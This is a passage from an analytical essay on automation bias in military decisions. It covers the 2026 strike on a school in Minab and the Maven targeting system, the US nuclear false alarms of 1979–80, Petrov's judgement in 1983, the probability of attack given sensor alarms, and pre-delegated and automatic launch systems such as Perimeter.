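The school was once inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. *Air Force Times* reported that satellite images show a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. But *The New York Times* reported in March that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took its coordinates for the strike from a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which the building still belonged to the compound.

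Planners used the Maven Smart System in the campaign. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says Maven combined radar signals, images, intercepted communications and other information into one picture of the battlefield, and then suggested which unit should strike a target and how. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target. Public reporting has not established that any AI did. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

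There was plenty of evidence that the target was a school. The school had its own website and was active on social media. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the Pentagon's investigation, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), mentions commercial satellite images from 2018 that showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database of military targets.

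Reports differ on what happened next. According to 凤凰网, which relays American media, officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. That would be an omission error. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

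CNN's sources described almost the reverse, with people overriding software that was right. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency".

Both accounts could be accurate, since the warnings may have come from a platform other than Maven, and the staff who expected Maven to raise an alert may not have been the people who ignored the warnings. But they call for different remedies. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before it makes recommendations. This should help staff who rely on Maven to alert them, but it would do much less for officials who proceed despite a warning.

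Unlike the Patriot crew, the planners did not face an incoming missile. The database entry had been out of date for about a decade, and the United States chose when the war would start. The pressure came from the plan to hit so many targets at once. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

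The failure to check old targets may have reflected priorities more than capacity. If an analyst needed an hour to compare an old target with recent images, fifty analysts could check 1,000 targets in 20 hours each, or about two and a half working days. The true figures may be much higher, and the analysts would have had other urgent work. But if checking took roughly this much work, commanders could have postponed strikes on doubtful targets without delaying the war. Maven's speed probably made the problem worse, because the software could plan a strike in minutes but did not make it any quicker to find out whether a building was still a barracks.

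Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a different view from its sources, summed up in its title. It points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare new satellite photos with old ones, would have had little reason to doubt the target. This view can be consistent with a finding of overreliance on AI. If staff expected Maven to do something it was not designed to do, that was both a human failing and automation bias.

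In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigation was nearly finished and attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the Pentagon would not publish the investigation until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News. A UN fact-finding mission had concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

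### Which errors count as automation bias

Automation bias is the leading explanation in only some of these cases, and the evidence for it varies a great deal.

| Case | Was the machine wrong? | Could people have found out in time? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Hardly, with about a minute and no wider air picture | Over-trust in the Army's settings and doctrine, and too little time |
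| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Unclear | Probably over-trust |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | No, on altitude | Yes, from the ship's own displays | Correct output overlooked or misread |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes | Yes, and officials did | Probably over-trust by the analyst |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Sometimes, by *+972*'s account | Disputed | Orders that tolerated errors and limited checking, if *+972* is right |
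| Minab, 2026 | Its data was out of date | Yes, over several years | Bad data, with haste and reported over-trust |

Imagining the same wrong information coming from a person or a piece of paper helps show whether automation mattered. A printed target list with the same outdated entry could have led to the same strike on Minab. A very similar error occurred without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office, but their maps and databases did not show the embassy's new location.

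Maven may have contributed to Minab by letting planners prepare more targets than anyone could check, even if nobody trusted it too much. People sometimes trust a machine more than they would a colleague, but in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, participants often followed human advisers too. Evidence that someone accepted a computer's mistake therefore does not alone show that they accepted it because it came from a computer.

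Hindsight also makes over-trust look more obvious than it was. After the strike on Minab, investigators knew which analyst's note from 2019 to look for, but before the strike it was one of a great many records in a system that the planners' database could not access. The 2018 images are stronger evidence that someone should have noticed, because a routine comparison of old and new pictures would have shown the change without anyone knowing in advance that this target mattered.

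The people who explain an accident often have an interest in the explanation. Blaming overreliance puts the fault on users, blaming bad data puts it on the agency that kept the database, and blaming AI error puts it on the company that made the software. Officials who tell reporters that humans were at fault may be protecting a valuable programme, and officials who blame AI may be protecting a commander. Most of what the public knows about Minab and the Chinese ship comes from anonymous officials, so their statements about causes deserve more caution than the physical facts.

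Reports also tend to become simpler as they spread. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI, but its headline mentions only AI. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that banning Maven would prevent another strike like the one in Minab, even though the old entry would still be in the database.

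Better records could settle some of these questions. If Central Command's staff did expect Maven to catch outdated entries, the next step is to find out why. They may have learned this from their training materials, in which case they were misinformed and behaved reasonably. If the materials instead required them to verify old targets themselves, and they had time to do so, Minab would be one of the clearest cases of automation bias in any recent war.

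## People and machines in nuclear attack warning

Nuclear false alarms are better documented than the strike on Minab. The US government has declassified minute-by-minute accounts of several false alarms from 1979 and 1980, when computers displayed Soviet attacks that were not happening. These accounts show how people caught a machine's mistake in time, which investigators of wartime errors can seldom study.

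### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described the American system after those alarms. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile several minutes later. A hot spot on the ground may look like a missile to the satellite but should not appear on radar, so the raw radar picture can help an officer at a warning centre judge whether a satellite alert is real.

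An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and an older radar network gave about 15. Warning of missiles launched from submarines off the North American coast could be as short as three to seven minutes.

In 1980, most sensor data went to computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and some radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so SAC officers could compare the results from NORAD's computers with the data from those sensors.

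If the data suggested a threat, duty officers held a conference call. The call ended if NORAD's commander judged that there was no threat. Otherwise, a second call brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect the forces. A third call would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. The president would have had three to seven minutes to decide, according to Robert Gates, a former White House official quoted by the National Security Archive.

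The modern chain is broadly similar. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the American system now raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. The table combines their description of automation with times from the older accounts.

| Step | Time | Automation in place | AI proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 25–30 minutes before impact by satellite, about 15 by older radar | Sensors detect launches and report them | Telling threats from normal activity |
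| Data fusion | No figure | Software combines sensor data and characterises the threat | Faster fusion, telling warheads from decoys |
| Assessment and conference | Under 6 minutes in one 1979 alarm, 5 minutes for a 1980 conference | Alerts escalate at preset thresholds | Faster confirmation, fewer false alarms |
| Options | No figure | Software displays options and their consequences | Recommending actions, updating targets |
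| Decision | 3–7 minutes | None before the decision, but software then composes the order | None |

The last column is mostly plans and informed guesses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising nuclear command, control and communications, but that people would keep the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that the military was very probably already adding advanced AI. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. But that work involved testing language models on research tasks and studying their risks, which is very different from running them in a warning centre.

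At about the same time, Lin (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public did not know how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) presume, as Shanahan does, that AI would influence nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

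Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which officers assessed detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 in the first half of 1980, or more than two a week. None of these detections was an attack. The senators counted four alarms over those 18 months that reached the second, more senior kind of call. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts five.

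Two of these alarms involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one of them covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, joined the threat assessment conference call within a minute. According to his memo *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the call ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast.

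On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test had somehow got into the live warning system, and the simulation was realistic enough that NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as one. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

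Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers had discovered that the warning was false, in an account attached to Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack would not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

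Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, though the president was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) states that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the facts, but also a reason to reassure the president.

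The alarms of 1980 came from a computer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. These messages normally reported zero missiles. Investigators concluded that a 46-cent chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes the false alarm on 3 June. SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200, and after six minutes 2,020. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for twelve minutes and then showed 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards, it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles.

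Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks. The last two clues existed only because the fault was random. If it had sent data showing the same plausible raid to every post, officers would have had to rely on the direct sensor feeds to recognize the data as false, as they did in November.

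SAC took less than two minutes to order its bomber crews to start their engines, before anyone had established whether the warning was real, because its duty officer had instructions to do so at any indication of an attack. The repairs after the June alarms added both human checking and automation. In most circumstances, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before giving the order. NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to other posts, which it previously could not see, and software that checked outgoing messages against the original data.

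People further from the sensors had less information. Gates recounts that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that day's alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The alarm of 3 June fits the 3 a.m. call better, since it began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a senior official could believe a false report given by telephone when he could not see the screens that contradicted it.

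Brown thought that new rules for test computers would prevent another alarm like the one in November 1979. Less than four months later, during a test at a new radar site, the warning system treated a simulated target as real, and NORAD opened a conference a minute later (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *False Events*, 1980). GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, found that false events were still occurring.

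Officials were reassured by how people had handled the alarms. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, because officials could have been jumpier if the alarms had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tensions were low in November 1979, so there was some scepticism from the beginning.

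Scepticism can also be dangerous. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence that trained officers can avoid a commission error, but they provide no evidence about omission errors because no attack occurred.

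### Why Petrov doubted the computer

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko displayed the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of a bunker near Moscow, correctly reported to his commander that the system was giving false information. The Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so an attack seemed more plausible than it had to the Americans in 1979.

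According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he believed the United States would have attacked with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also doubted the satellite system, which was new. Depp and Scharre add that early-warning radars had not detected any missiles.

The radar evidence would have been weak at first, since radars detect missiles several minutes after satellites do, but it would have become stronger over time. The small number of missiles was useful immediately. No second sensor could have supplied that clue, because it depended on an assumption about how a government would probably begin a nuclear war. If American planners had chosen to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack.

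Petrov did not claim to have been sure. In a Los Angeles Times interview, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about whether he would start a world war. He had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. This is a question of calibrated trust, and it was easier for Petrov because the system was new. A system that has been right on every shift for years is harder to doubt.

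Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is possible, but his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters. Petrov could, however, give his superiors a reason to disbelieve it.

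### What a second alarm adds

In the earlier example, one alarm on a calm night raised the chance of an attack from one in a million to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose a second sensor also raises an alarm. Like the first, it detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 nights without an attack.

The calculation is easiest with odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the chance of that alarm if there is an attack, divided by its chance if there is none:

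odds after the alarm = odds before × (0.99 ÷ 0.001) = odds before × 990

One alarm raises the odds of an attack from one to a million to 990 to a million. If the second sensor's errors are independent of the first's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again. That makes them about 980,000 to a million, or roughly a 50 percent chance of attack.

But suppose that both signals pass through the same computer, and that a false alarm from the first sensor now comes with one from the second about one time in ten instead of one time in 1,000. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.99 ÷ 0.1, or about 10, and the chance of attack is about 1 percent. The table also shows the results for a crisis in which the chance of attack was already one in 1,000.

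| Evidence | Calm night (1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms with independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, with a tenth of false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |

On the calm night, an officer who wrongly assumed that the sensors were independent would overestimate the chance of attack about fiftyfold. In the crisis, the same mistake would raise the estimate from 91 percent to 99.9 percent, so the officer would think the chance that nothing is coming was about one in 1,000 when it was about one in 11.

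A "99 percent detection" rate means that the computer raises an alarm in 99 of every 100 attacks, but it can easily be misread as a 99 percent chance that an alarm signals a real attack. If a billion otherwise calm nights included 1,000 attacks, and the computer detected 990 of them but also raised about a million false alarms, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An officer who misread the figure would overestimate the chance of attack by a factor of about 1,000. In 1983 the Soviet computer rated its warning as highly reliable, but even an accurate rating of the signal would not have given Petrov the probability of an attack.

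The invented false-alarm rate makes the machine more reliable than the American system was. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, alarms serious enough for the second kind of conference occurred about once every four months, roughly eight times as often as in the example.

As in the earlier example of a blank radar, an independent sensor that detects nothing can greatly lower the estimated chance of attack, which helps explain why American officers found the blank sensor displays so convincing. The calculation can also include Petrov's clue that only five missiles appeared. Suppose that one American attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five would then divide the odds of attack by 50, reducing a 50 percent chance to about 2 percent.

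A fused display can hide the information an officer needs for this reasoning. If the screen shows only that satellite and radar data both confirm an attack, the officer cannot tell whether the two signals arrived separately or passed through the same faulty processor. In June 1980, the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as NORAD's results, so officers could see that the readings and results disagreed. Good fusion software could flag such a conflict, perhaps faster than a person would, but its designers would have to preserve the separate readings and anticipate that the processing might fail.

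### What AI could improve

Better software could make warnings more accurate, but how much this helps an officer judge an alarm depends on which error it reduces. If AI raised the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, it would miss a tenth as many attacks, but an alarm would be almost exactly as likely to be real as before. Reducing false alarms would help the officer far more. If they fell from one in 1,000 nights to one in 100,000, a single alarm would imply a 9 percent chance of attack on the calm night and 99 percent in the crisis. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats sooner by combining data from several sensors.

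Faster detection could also give leaders more time. Horowitz suggests that this could let them think more deliberately and reduce the pressure to strike in response to a false warning. If officers needed two minutes instead of six to assess an alarm, a president who would have had five minutes could have nine. Or the officers could use the four minutes saved to wait for radar confirmation. Either would be a gain, provided that commanders did not use the time to demand more options or plan a faster launch.

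People make mistakes too. Horowitz argues that algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance on operators who are tired, angry or badly trained. The repairs at NORAD support a modest version of this argument, because automatic checks on outgoing messages could catch corrupted numbers before anyone had to judge them. These checks did not require anything like modern AI.

Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would be as reckless as some critics fear, because they want their systems to work, they test them strictly, and their leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. These are good reasons to expect caution about letting software judge an attack by itself, but they are less reassuring about gradual changes, such as a better summary one year and fewer watch officers the next. Each change could pass its tests while the people left in the chain lost their independent view.

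### Rare attacks and opaque models

There is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks on which to train software. Horowitz points out that designers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, which increases the risk of flaws. The problem is smaller for recognising a single launch, since countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites. It is much greater for judging whether a pattern of launches is an attack, as Petrov had to do.

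Testing has the same problem. One false alarm in 100,000 nights is one in about 274 years, so no government could confirm that rate by waiting. Engineers could run millions of simulated nights, but these would include only the faults and enemy tricks that someone had thought of. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to guard against spoofing and unreliable results. This could help, but the two systems might still make the same mistake if both were trained on simulations with the same assumptions about how an enemy would attack.

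Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 test for a real attack, because a realistic test supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would, and recognising the error would have required looking beyond that data. But Brown's account shows that the simulated attack did not reach the direct feeds from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. An AI that also received those feeds could have detected the contradiction, though one that received only NORAD's processed data might well have been fooled. Lin's argument would apply fully if a test or an enemy deception fed false data into every sensor channel.

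Opacity makes such mistakes harder to find. An engineer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, and investigators in 1980 could trace the false missiles to a particular component. Lin explains that an advanced machine-learning system stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical values, and people generally cannot extract understandable rules from them. An officer who asked why the system was 97 percent confident of an attack might get a list of correlated signals, but no causal explanation to check against actual events.

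Lin also describes a chain in which AI processes all the sensor data and sends the national leader a confident recommendation. This would satisfy governments' pledges of human control but leave the leader with no other information. Brzezinski was nearly in that position, but a third call, from someone who had learned what the other sensors showed, saved him.

### When a summary sets the terms

The wording of a machine's output can influence a decision before anyone discusses it. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm trained to detect missiles being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which describes what it detected, or "preparing to launch", a conclusion that may be wrong. An analyst may look for more information after reading "fueling" but think the question is settled after reading "preparing to launch".

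*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop on such bias at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they worked from intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, AI also warned them when bias might affect their decisions, but did not recommend what to do.

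People tended to treat the AI's output as confirmation when it matched their group's expectations, and were more likely to set it aside than explore it when it did not. Few groups described asking what the model assumed or how they would detect an error in it. Participants also thought that clear graphs and confidence intervals made the output seem more credible, and that the timing of machine warnings could change what a group discussed and when. Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator" because it could also expose hidden assumptions and suggest alternatives.

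These observations come from a discussion among people who knew it was about bias. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how many took part or measure how often the AI changed a decision, so the workshop cannot show whether the warnings in the third round helped. The selective trust they describe matches the experiments in which people accepted algorithmic advice that suited their existing views. In the student's simulated nuclear crises, however, some people followed a bad warning even though the other indicators suggested little danger. A warning system might therefore have to work both for leaders who believe it too readily and for those who believe it only when it confirms their fears.

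Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely, and expects the answer to change over time. Early enthusiasm may lead people to trust a new system more than its performance justifies, so the main danger at first would be automation bias. Later, people may distrust a system that has become better than they realise, and officers might dismiss good warnings. Training that simply told officers to be more sceptical would help at first but do harm later.

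The damage from a false warning also depends on a country's weapons. Lin notes that a government without vulnerable land-based missiles would not have to launch before an attack arrived, so it could wait when the warning was uncertain. Horowitz similarly expects governments that are confident they could retaliate after a strike to take fewer risks with AI. Governments that most fear losing their weapons have the strongest reason to want faster warning, and would have the least time to find out that a warning was wrong.

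## Military responses authorised in advance

Pre-delegation means making part of a military decision before a crisis. In the 1950s, the United States gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Many armed forces have defences that fire automatically once a crew enables them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed or cut off its leaders.

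| | Eisenhower's instructions to commanders | Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | The president, revising drafts by officials | Designers and the armed service, then the crew that chooses the mode | Designers and military leaders, with permission from the national leader in a crisis |
| What triggers action | A major attack, with no time or no means to consult the president | A radar track that meets stored criteria | Nuclear explosions on home territory and lost contact with the leadership |
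| Who can stop it | The commander, or the president once contact returns | The crew, if it acts before the shot | Probably officers in a reserve command post |
| What is disputed | How much leeway the secret passages left | Whether crews who approve shots really judge them | Whether it could ever launch without a person, and what it can do now |

### Commanders with nuclear authority

The first responses authorised in advance were for air defence. In February 1955 a scientific panel advised President Eisenhower to give the armed forces "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" against Soviet bombers, because an attack would leave too little time to ask him. The panel thought that small warheads exploding at high altitude would do little harm on the ground. Eisenhower signed the authority in April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous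 Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). In 1957 the general in charge of continental air defence told a magazine that his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off", but that he did not need to ask Washington.

Broader instructions followed, covering attacks on American territory and on forces abroad. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He expected only six or seven top commanders to read them. The final version listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on a large American force. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could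 communicate with the president or a successor.

The instructions also limited what commanders could hit. Kennedy and Johnson both kept Eisenhower's rules. According to the National Security Archive's description of a 1964 memo to Johnson, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. After other attacks, they had to "make every effort" to reach the president first, as far as they could without losing their forces. If Soviet troops attacked Americans in Europe, commanders could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory, unless the United States was also under attack.

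Strategic Air Command could strike the Soviet Union itself if Soviet forces had attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president. The declassified part of its instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, refers to an attack confirmed by approved procedures and a loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Soviet engineers later chose very similar conditions for Perimeter. The Atlantic commander's instructions allowed retaliatory aircraft to be recalled if they were launched by mistake, which is impossible with missiles. He had to warn the crews that they might receive a recall order before they reached their targets, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*.

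Some of the conditions were loose. Burr points out that the instructions, apart from the reference to missiles, did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander could have started a nuclear war without asking the president.

Leaders could still narrow this authority after granting it, as they did during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The rules for air defences around Florida allowed only conventional weapons. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, asked the Joint Chiefs whether this overrode his advance authority, and warned them that most units with Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs replied that the defences around Florida were to stay non-nuclear unless events elsewhere indicated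 a wider attack. An officer in their war room checked and found that Gerhart was mostly right about the warheads, though 34 sites had two conventional ones each. The unit on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles. Elsewhere, because of earlier purchases, officials who wanted a conventional defence would have had very little to mount one with.

Part of the text remains secret, so historians cannot rule out exceptions that gave commanders more freedom. Burr reports that a defence official apparently objected to full release in 2001 because some passages related to war plans still in effect. A 1998 Los Angeles Times article, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, quoted sources who said some elements of pre-delegation still existed. The White House would not comment.

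### Defences that fire automatically

Phalanx, a ship's gun with its own radar, shoots at missiles that have got past all other defences. Like Aegis and Patriot, it can fire by itself. Engineers write the criteria for identifying a threat, such as speed, height and direction. The armed service decides which mode is the default, and the crew decides when to switch Phalanx on.

Defences of this kind have traditionally relied on if-then rules. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that rule-based systems can be very reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have. A ship's gun, for example, might have a rule to fire at anything approaching at an altitude below 100 metres and a speed above 200 metres a second. If a friendly jet with a damaged radio flew low and fast towards the ship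 for help, it would meet the rule, and the gun would kill the pilot while working as designed.

The main dispute about these defences, which the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 raised, is whether crews who approve shots really judge them.

Such defences normally destroy something that is approaching, just as Eisenhower's most permissive rules covered bombers in the air and ships at sea. A mistake can kill an aircrew or everyone on an airliner, but it does not by itself bomb another country.

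### Perimeter

Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering a nuclear launch, entered service in 1986. It uses command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack destroyed the normal communication links, the rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the launch order. They could transmit for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could launch even if their crews were dead, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig.

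The same chapter gives three conditions for retaliating without a direct order from the national leader. Equipment must confirm that contact with the leader has been lost, detectors must record nuclear explosions on national territory, and the leader must have given permission in advance. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for the research organisation RAND, says the system would usually be off in calm periods. In a crisis, its sensors would monitor for light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure. An official in a deep bunker would then make the final decision.

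Engineers originally planned something closer to a doomsday machine. If a leader activated Perimeter and did not send a stop order within a set period, it would launch the rockets automatically. According to the 2001 chapter, officials rejected this plan partly because they might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun.

Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger. Viktor Surikov, who helped design a trigger that used sensors, told an American interviewer in 1993 that two senior officials had approved it but that Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, had rejected it. The interview summary in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records that the trigger "was never realized". General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviet Union had halted work on automatic systems because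 they were too dangerous and unreliable. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, for use only in crises.

Written records support Danilevich and Surikov's account. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss switching on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and telling the enemy about it. The documents show that the leadership did not support the idea and that the system never operated this way. Someone would therefore still have had to assess the situation, though nobody has established how free that person was to refuse.

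Soviet documents cannot show what Perimeter does today. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service. The paper also mentions an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter's central software uses artificial intelligence. That could mean anything from if-then rules to a modern machine-learning model, which would be much harder for engineers to inspect.

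### What a veto requires

Suppose an automatic gun fires 10 seconds after it displays a threat, and a sailor needs 20 seconds to check the threat against another radar. The sailor has a stop button, but must decide whether to press it when the check is only half finished, without knowing whether the threat is real. The sailor therefore cannot use the button to stop only the mistaken shots. Stopping every shot would prevent those mistakes but leave the ship defenceless.

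A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears five kilometres away arrives in about 17 seconds. If the gun had to wait for a sailor's approval, the missile would hit the ship before the sailor finished checking. The crew can still make useful judgements over a longer period. If they know that friendly aircraft will return within the hour, they can switch the gun off beforehand. They can also stop a second shot when the first was plainly a mistake.

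More time helps the supervisor only if they can use it to learn something. Barrett imagines a crisis in which terrorists explode a nuclear bomb near Moscow after Russian leaders have activated Perimeter. The official in the bunker feels the blast, sees that the sensors have registered a nuclear explosion and finds the lines to headquarters dead. The official has about an hour to launch, but no more information. They can only reason from general knowledge, for example that the United States would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with one bomb. Petrov reasoned in much the same way in 1983, but he could also ask colleagues about other sensors.

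### How over-trust moves to earlier choices

When nobody can check a machine before it acts, people have to do their checking in advance, and they can trust it too much at that stage. This can first happen when they write the conditions under which it will act. An officer who imagines an American attack on Moscow will find nuclear explosions and dead telephone lines very convincing evidence of one. To see the weakness in these conditions, the officer has to imagine what else could meet them. Barrett's list includes a terrorist bomb, an attack by a third country, and a meteorite that explodes around the time a cyberattack or technical fault cuts communications. Patriot's very broad criteria for identifying enemy missiles were the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

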